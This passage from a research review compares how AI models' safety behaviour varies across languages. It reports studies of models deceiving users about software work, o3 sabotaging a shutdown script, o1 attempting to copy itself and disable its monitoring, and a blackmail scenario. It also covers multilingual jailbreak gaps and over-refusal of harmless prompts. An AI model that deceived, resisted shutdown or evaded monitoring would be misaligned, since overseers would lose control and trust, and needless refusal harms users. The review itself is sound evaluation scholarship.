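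The largest increases were in Dutch, Italian and French. The list of languages doesn't match any familiar contrast between East and West, and the amount of text available for each language didn't predict the split.

Fukui also tested whether the results followed "power distance", the degree to which people in a country accept unequal power. The abstract links power distance to the split between languages, but the analysis correlates it with a second measure, a "dissociation index", which adds private thoughts to protective speech and subtracts sexual content. The correlation across 16 languages was not significant by the usual standard (r = 0.474, p = .064). The index rose in 15 of the 16 languages, which Fukui interprets as hidden conflict. But agents that simply followed the instruction would also raise the index, because they would use more protective words and less sexual content.

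The most important check was the last study, which gave the instruction to two other models. The table shows the instruction's effect on the pathology index as Hedges' g, where a negative number means an improvement.

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.844 | +0.771 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.210 | −0.497 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.617 | −0.144 |

The harmful effect in Japanese appeared only in Llama. The Japanese results for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen do not differ significantly from zero, and neither does Qwen's English result. The comparison between models is uncertain because the instruction did not reliably make GPT-4o-mini or Qwen use more protective words, as it had with Llama, so it may have had little effect on them. The keyword counts were also sensitive to small changes in method. One ratio of group words to individual words for GPT-4o-mini changed from 1.4 to 1,555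 when Fukui corrected the handling of a single Japanese suffix.

The abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, meaning that the researcher published the hypotheses before collecting the data. But according to the methods section, the first study, in which Fukui discovered the reversal, was exploratory.

Fukui also gave the instruction in English in every condition, so it matched the language of the conversation only when the conversation was in English. A model may apply an English rule less readily to a scene in Japanese. Developers often write their instructions in English, so the finding could matter in practice, but a fair comparison of languages would translate the instruction too. None of the ten characters was an AI, so the simulations give no particular reason to think that stories about robots caused the differences.

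### Deception and self-preservation

Tests of deception and self-preservation are closer to the decisions AI characters face in fiction. Truong and colleagues audited one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in six languages and had a judge model score five behaviours from 1 to 10. The table shows two of these, and the other three were emotional manipulation, self-serving bias and encouraging a user's delusions.

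| Language | Deception towards the user | Self-preservation | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.03 | 1.00 | 2.06 |
| English | 2.41 | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| Spanish | 2.41 | 3.40 | 2.63 |
| Arabic | 2.69 | 1.00 | 2.64 |
| Portuguese | 2.62 | 2.60 | 2.65 |
| Vietnamese | 2.59 | 4.40 | 3.16 |

Truong and colleagues estimate that most of this model's training text is in Chinese and English, and they count the other four as lower-resource languages. Those four averaged 34.2% higher. Truong and colleagues suggest that safety training covers them less well, but acknowledge that translation may have contributed.

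Without the self-preservation column, the gap shrinks from 34% to about 18%. The self-preservation scores also don't rise or fall consistently with the amount of text in each language, since Arabic has the lowest possible score and Spanish one of the highest. These scores may rest on very few conversations. Truong and colleagues averaged only over scenarios in which the behaviour appeared in at least one language, and as few as five conversations could produce averages such as 3.40 and 4.40.

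Comparing Chinese with English is more informative for the narrative hypothesis, since the model was trained on plenty of text in both. Their averages are almost identical. That counts slightly against the hypothesis, but this is one model from a Chinese developer, which may have given it thorough safety training in both languages. Truong and colleagues did not test Japanese or Hindi. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to translate and to score, and it may score some languages more strictly than others.

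*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese and English on a larger scale, with seven models and 360 matched pairs of prompts about software projects. In half the scenarios, which test what the paper calls active deception, the user asks for something impossible, such as proof from a few tests that a program has no defects. The response counts as deceptive if the model identifies the problem in its written reasoning but presents the goal as achievable in its answer. The other half cover passive deception and are closer to a refusal test, because the user openly asks for help in misleading someone, for example by reporting that a failed launch succeeded.

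Overall, the models deceived about equally often in Chinese and English. Active deception rates were 57.1% in Chinese and 58.8% in English, and passive deception rates were 64.3% and 63.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Individual models did differ between languages, but not in a consistent direction. Qwen3.7-Max showed 12.8 percentage points more active deception in English, and Kimi-K2.6 showed 5 points more in Chinese, though both come from Chinese companies. For passive deception, Gemini 3.5 Flash was 13.3 points worse in Chinese and GLM-5.2 was 6.1 points worse in English. If Chinese writing about AI made models more or less honest, most of them would probably shift in the same direction. Differences in how developers trained their models fit the pattern better, though the developers may also have used quite different Chinese text.

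The choice of model and pressure from the user both affected deception much more than language did. Under neutral conditions, the rate of active deception ranged from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 90.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the user added pressure, such as a warning about the consequences of failure, GPT-5.5's rate rose to 55%. The judge, Kimi-K2.6, was also one of the models tested, but it agreed with human annotators on 94 of 100 responses.

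The scenarios are also a limited test of whether stories about AI influence models. An assistant that tells a manager what he wants to hear behaves more like an obliging employee than like HAL 9000, and a model could learn to do this from office correspondence. The nearly equal rates in Chinese and English therefore don't rule out a difference in situations closer to fiction, where the model's own survival or power is at stake.

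### Cooperation and a mistranslated goal

Several researchers have used the prisoner's dilemma to compare how models behave in different languages. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that models played inconsistently across languages and suggests that language and biases from the training data influenced how they played.

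A later study, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), tested five commercial models with the same prompt files in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. It found that the Arabic and Chinese versions list the outcomes as penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. A model that took this literally would aim for the largest penalty, so the paper treats the five prompts as five different tasks. The same problem could explain some of the inconsistency in *FAIRGAME*.

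*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that the effect of language depended on the model. Letting the players exchange messages made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in Arabic, but generally made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in English, Arabic and Vietnamese.

### Shutdown tests in more than one language

The best-known tests of self-preservation put a model in a situation that a reader of science fiction would recognise. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews three of them. The first is Anthropic's blackmail scenario. In the second, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. In the third, the evaluator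 Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strong goal and let it find out that its developers planned to replace it. The model tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5%.

No published study seems to have run these three tests in several languages, although developers may report such comparisons in the documents that accompany new models. Running the shutdown test in Japanese and English would test the narrative hypothesis more directly than using war games or software reports, because the model would face a version of the choice that HAL and Atom make so differently.

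When Palisade added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, o3's rate of interference fell from 79 in 100 to 7 in 100. A Japanese translation that made this instruction slightly more or less firm could by itself create a large gap between languages. Researchers comparing languages would therefore need several independent translations, and native speakers to compare how binding each one sounds.

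The choice of model also matters. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied with the shutdown, and recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test, so they would probably look equally safe in both languages whatever they had learned. Grok 4 might have the opposite problem, because it still interfered about 90% of the time under a stricter instruction. A suitable model would resist in perhaps a third of English runs. The researchers would have to vary both the prompt language and the reasoning language.

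They would also need many more runs than Touchent used. A study needs about 350 runs in each language to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 30%. Detecting that the gap between the two languages is 10 points larger for an AI facing shutdown than for a human employee facing dismissal would take about 700 runs for each of the four combinations of language and character.

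## Refusal of harmful requests across languages

Researchers have tested refusal of harmful requests far more often, and in more languages, than deception or resistance to shutdown. The wrongdoer in a refusal test is a human, so stories about AI should have little effect on the results. The results therefore show how much a model's behaviour can vary between languages for other reasons.

### The gap in 2023 and 2024

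Early chat models refused harmful requests much less reliably in low-resource languages, which have little training text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes two of the studies that established this. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found that a widely used model's safeguards failed on under 1% of unsafe requests in English, but the rate reached 79% in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues (2024) found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users meant no harm.

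*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reprints results from another early study, by Wang and colleagues (2024), which scored how harmless four models' answers were in ten languages. The table shows five of those languages, and higher scores mean more harmless answers.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Japanese | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
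| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 91.9 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 62.6 |
| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 78.4 | 83.0 | 70.1 | 78.1 |
| Llama 2 | 85.4 | 73.5 | 63.5 | 71.0 | Not given |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 89.4 | 36.8 | 60.2 | 18.4 |

All four models scored highest in English. The amount of training text probably explains some of the other differences, since ChatGPT and Vicuna did worst in Bengali. But ChatGPT and PaLM-2 scored lower in Japanese than in Hindi, which has far less web text, and Japanese was PaLM-2's worst language of the ten.

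Some recent models show almost no gap between languages. According to *Section 8*, part of a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, 97.84% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmless, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The subject of the request mattered more than the language, and the model failed on over a quarter of the requests about illegal and controlled substances. However, none of the seven languages has as little text available as Swahili or Javanese.

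### Models that are weakest in English

The old pattern has reversed for some developers' models. Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English with translations into Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from five developers, most of them at four levels of randomness in word choice, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 3,150 prompts ten times, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers.

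Across all ten languages, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% for the safest Claude configuration to 28.1% for the least safe Grok one. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, both low-resource languages, as earlier research would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any other language. Those 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Different settings of one model behave much alike, so 22 overstates the number of separate cases. When the researchers kept one setting per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models.

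The difference was largest for Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Little of this difference seems to come from Grok misunderstanding the other languages and so giving no useful help. The researchers checked for such failures with another model and found them in only 2.2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Excluding those answers, along with prompts that a filter had blocked, raised the Javanese rate to 16.1%, still well below the English rate.

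Zhang and colleagues don't know why these models are weaker in English. When they used XSafety, a different set of requests, they again found 22 reversed configurations out of 53, but eight more were GPT configurations and eight fewer were Grok ones. Whether English is a model's weakest language therefore depends partly on which requests researchers use.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

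Zhang and colleagues' item response model separates a model's robustness (θ) from the request's hardness in English (β), the language's general difficulty (γ) and a gap peculiar to that request in that language (τ):

P(safe) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The adjustment δ changes the model's robustness for the language, while α and σ scale the result and turn it into a probability.

In an invented example, α is 1, a model has a robustness of 2 and a request has a hardness of 0. In a second language, δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.2. A faulty translation then adds a τ of 2.

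| Invented example | θ + δ | β + γ + τ | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 0 | 88% |
| Second language, good translation | 1.7 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Second language, faulty translation | 1.7 | 2.2 | 38% |

Most of the drop from the first percentage to the last comes from the translation, so someone who saw only those two figures might wrongly conclude that the model had hardly any safety training in the second language.

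Real gaps can be even larger. In Bengali, the mistranslated request about hot-wiring a car has a τ of 8.2, and the grader counted only 43% of the answers to it as safe. The Chinese version, which is a closer translation, has a τ of 2.4, and the grader counted 88% of the answers as safe.

The data alone cannot separate γ from τ. If every request is harder in Bengali, the cause could be a general difficulty with Bengali or a separate problem with each of the 315 requests. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike in all ten languages and assumed that their gaps were close to zero. They also assumed that most of the other gaps were small. In simulations, choosing requests this way worked well when translation made some requests harder and others easier, but it did worse than choosing at random when translation made half of them harder and none easier.

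Under these assumptions, 44% of the remaining requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English, even after accounting for the language's general difficulty. In the other seven languages, the share was 17% to 27%. Most of the largest gaps were in requests about physical crimes, such as theft and weapons offences. Requests about discrimination had smaller gaps.

The researchers also left out one language at a time and predicted which answers in it would be safe. Their predictions scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even without estimates of γ or τ for the missing language. A model's general robustness and a request's hardness in English therefore explain much of how safely the model answers in a new language. This fits the evidence from models' internal activity that widely used languages share a mechanism for refusing.

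### Requests written for ten countries

A translated test covers the harms that its English-speaking writers thought of. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses requests built around the institutions of ten countries. One Korean request concerns fraud with *jeonse*, a lump-sum housing deposit. Language models drafted the requests in each country's main language, and two native speakers per country selected the best.

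The test has 450 adversarial prompts per country. Each prompt had already drawn a harmful answer from one of three older GPT or Gemini models, so the overall rates are high by design, and Claude may have had an advantage. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers across ten leading models, the percentages for three of them, and the ten models' average score on general-knowledge questions.

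| Language and country | Ten models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, United States | 34.5 | 4.0 | 40.4 | 30.4 | 89.2 |
| Indonesian, Indonesia | 38.7 | 2.9 | 42.0 | 33.3 | 85.3 |
| Turkish, Türkiye | 39.1 | 3.8 | 33.8 | 30.9 | 84.5 |
| Hindi, India | 42.2 | 1.8 | 48.7 | 36.7 | 84.9 |
| French, France | 43.6 | 3.3 | 52.9 | 34.7 | 86.0 |
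| German, Germany | 43.9 | 4.9 | 36.2 | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Japanese, Japan | 47.9 | 6.0 | 58.0 | 38.9 | 85.8 |
| Spanish, Spain | 48.3 | 4.2 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 87.7 |
| Korean, South Korea | 52.8 | 7.1 | 45.3 | 61.8 | 84.4 |
| Arabic, UAE | 57.0 | 21.1 | 63.8 | 78.4 | 84.7 |

English was the safest language on average, but the amount of available text doesn't explain the order of the others. Models did worse in Spanish than in Turkish, Indonesian or Hindi. GPT-5.4 was safer in Turkish and German than in English. The model mattered far more than the language, with average rates from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. Each language was also paired with one country and its own set of requests, so the high Arabic rate could be due to the Emirati requests rather than the language.

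Choi and colleagues found that models did not refuse more in the languages they knew unusually well. They tested the models' knowledge with the same 500 questions in all ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher scores went with fewer unsafe answers, with a correlation of −0.47. But a model that is weak in general may both know less and refuse less in every language. When the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03.

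Subtracting the language averages also removes any difficulty that all ten models have with a language, so competence could still matter in that way. The table gives little sign of this. The correlation between the first and last columns is about −0.43 across all ten languages, but only about −0.05 without English. But the knowledge scores for the other nine languages are all within four points of one another, and competence could matter much more in languages that models barely know.

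### When a failure to understand looks safe

In Choi and colleagues' study, weak comprehension had a clearer effect on the 27 models built for particular countries. The researchers counted irrelevant or incoherent answers separately from refusals.

| Model | Unsafe | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (French) | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Param2-17B (Hindi) | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
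| Sarvam-105B (Hindi) | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |

Param2 gave fewer unsafe answers than Sarvam, but it hardly ever refused, and most of its answers had nothing to do with the request. Across all 27 models, those that gave fewer unsafe answers tended to give more irrelevant ones (a correlation of −0.81). Some of that correlation is inevitable because an answer can't be both unsafe and irrelevant. The ten leading models almost never gave irrelevant answers, so irrelevance doesn't explain the differences between languages in their results.

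Tests that contain only harmful requests can also make a generally reluctant model look safe. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) included 125 harmless prompts among its 500, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless ones in Punjabi.

### Small gaps and unstable labels

How consistent models seem across languages depends heavily on the measure. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) covers 335 types of harm in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A refusal scores 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 in all four languages, but only because the developers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores therefore show that the filters work in these languages, but not how the models would have responded or how many harmless requests the filters block.

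On average, the other 12 models scored 0.03 lower on the full set than on the English prompts alone. Since the full set includes the English prompts, the gap between English and the other three languages is larger, about 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53, which implies a score of about 0.49 in the other languages. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models did slightly better on the full set. These gaps are small compared with the differences between models, whose scores range from 0.17 to 0.89. *AIR-BENCH Live* gives no separate score for Japanese.

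Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report far less consistency. Their prompts cover subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them from English into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models answered each prompt once in every language, and GPT-4o labelled the answers safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to all 12 versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time.

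That figure probably overstates the inconsistency. If each version independently had an 84% chance of receiving the usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. A harmless explanation in Hindi and a refusal in Tamil also count as disagreement, though both may be acceptable. Each model answered only once, so some of the disagreement might also appear between two answers in the same language. Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers per prompt and found that models' answers varied more between attempts in low-resource languages.

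The differences between languages followed a pattern, with more safe answers in Hindi and Marathi and more refusals and ambiguous answers in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. The researchers suggest this is because models saw less of the latter three in training. The limit of 200 tokens per answer may also have contributed, because the same content often takes more tokens in less common scripts, and an answer that is cut off is more likely to seem ambiguous.

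### Translated requests and local ones

Translation errors are common even in established tests. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 MultiJail translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in 66 more. In one Bengali prompt, a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling medicine. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Bad translations account for some of the most extreme results but have much less effect on a language's average.

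Unchecked machine translation can be far worse. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) found errors in 71% of sampled Bengali translations and 36% of sampled Malay translations. After automatic checks and revisions, the rates fell to 12% and 3%.

Material written by native speakers avoids these errors but makes languages harder to compare. Ning and colleagues combined it with translations and versions adapted to local culture. On their measure of vulnerability, where lower is safer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.9 in Thai, 14.0 in English and 28.3 in Hungarian. The model may be that much less safe in Hungarian, or the Hungarian material may be harder.

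Half of the types of harm that Choi and colleagues tested are the same in every country, and half are specific to one country. The ten leading models gave unsafe answers to 44.2% of the prompts about shared types and 45.3% of those about local types. The prompts about shared types also mention local banks, apps and laws, so the small difference doesn't show that translated tests are adequate.

### Graders that read some languages badly

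Nearly all these studies use a language model as the grader, and the grader, like the model under test, can misunderstand text in some languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that automated graders differed materially from human experts in the ten-language test that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led. The differences were largest in Japanese and Telugu. Automated grading is evidently not always reliable even in a language with plenty of training text, such as Japanese, so an apparent gap between Japanese and English can come from the grader.

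Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.64 between GPT-4o and human annotators in Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's study, and 0.66 between GPT-5.2 and native speakers in Choi and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues report 0.87, but they had only 30 answers per language. Agreement was perfect in Arabic, Korean and Swahili and lowest in Bengali, Chinese and Javanese. Native speakers judged the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers. The human graders for the other languages relied on Google Translate, which could hide the same nuances that the machine grader missed.

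The choice of grader also affects the measured rates. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, the share of GPT-4o mini's answers graded unsafe rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. That increase is about as large as many of the differences between languages in these studies.

Sabadin and colleagues found similar problems in moderation systems, which flag harmful messages. They tested five open systems in 11 languages on pairs of similar-looking messages, one harmful and one not, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur used in solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than individual native speakers. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew. Two of the three researchers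 work for Tuteliq, a company the paper mentions only as their employer.

### A field that works mostly in English

Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. They searched abstracts for "safe" and "safety" and discarded the 28% that were about something else. By their yearly counts, 169 of the remaining papers, or about 78%, studied only English, and 49 covered at least one other language. Choi and colleagues cite the review for a figure of over 90%, which these counts don't support.

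The review describes a widening gap between the number of English-only papers and the number of others, from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024. However, the share of papers on other languages rose from 14% to 23%. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Other languages mostly appeared in large comparisons, and few papers were devoted to any one of them. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, which makes it easy to mistake a finding about English for one about models in general.

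Developers have had the same bias. Yong and colleagues examined the technical reports of 24 leading models. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and testing in several languages.

### Testing the explanations

Uneven safety training across languages explains the early results well, since developers did most of this training in English and the models refused most reliably in English. Uneven training explains the recent results only if the languages covered now vary by developer, because GPT models tend to refuse less reliably in low-resource languages, while Grok and DeepSeek models can refuse less reliably in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety. Limited command of a language explains why some small models give irrelevant answers, but it explains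 few of the differences between leading models.

Local norms have some effect, though the evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to review 30 prompts that were translated perfectly but showed unusually large gaps between languages. In 12 prompts, the speakers found a concept foreign to the culture or a request that sounded less threatening in their language. One Bengali prompt, for example, was about escaping the FBI.

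Even when local norms matter, a model may not have learned them from text in the local language. Choi and colleagues tested whether models notice taboos, such as giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France. For France, Germany and Spain, models noticed slightly more of them in the local language. For Japan, South Korea, India and Türkiye, they did slightly better in English, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers suggest that much of the detailed writing about non-European societies is in English. If that also holds for writing about how Japanese people see robots, a Japanese prompt may not be the best way to get a model to draw on it.

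The AI stories told in a language don't clearly predict whether models will refuse more or less in that language. A model that learned from Doraemon might be more eager to help a user, even with a request it should refuse, while one that learned from Atom might put other people's safety first. Japanese also doesn't make models more cautious in general. Claude Opus 4.6 was much less willing to launch a nuclear weapon in Japanese in Touchent's desperate scenario, but it gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of Choi and colleagues' prompts in Japanese and 4.0% in English, a difference that could be chance.

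AI appears in these tests only as a topic. For instance, one of Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's categories includes conspiracy theories about AI. These requests test whether the model will help a person spread a false story, and the model's own survival or power is not at stake.
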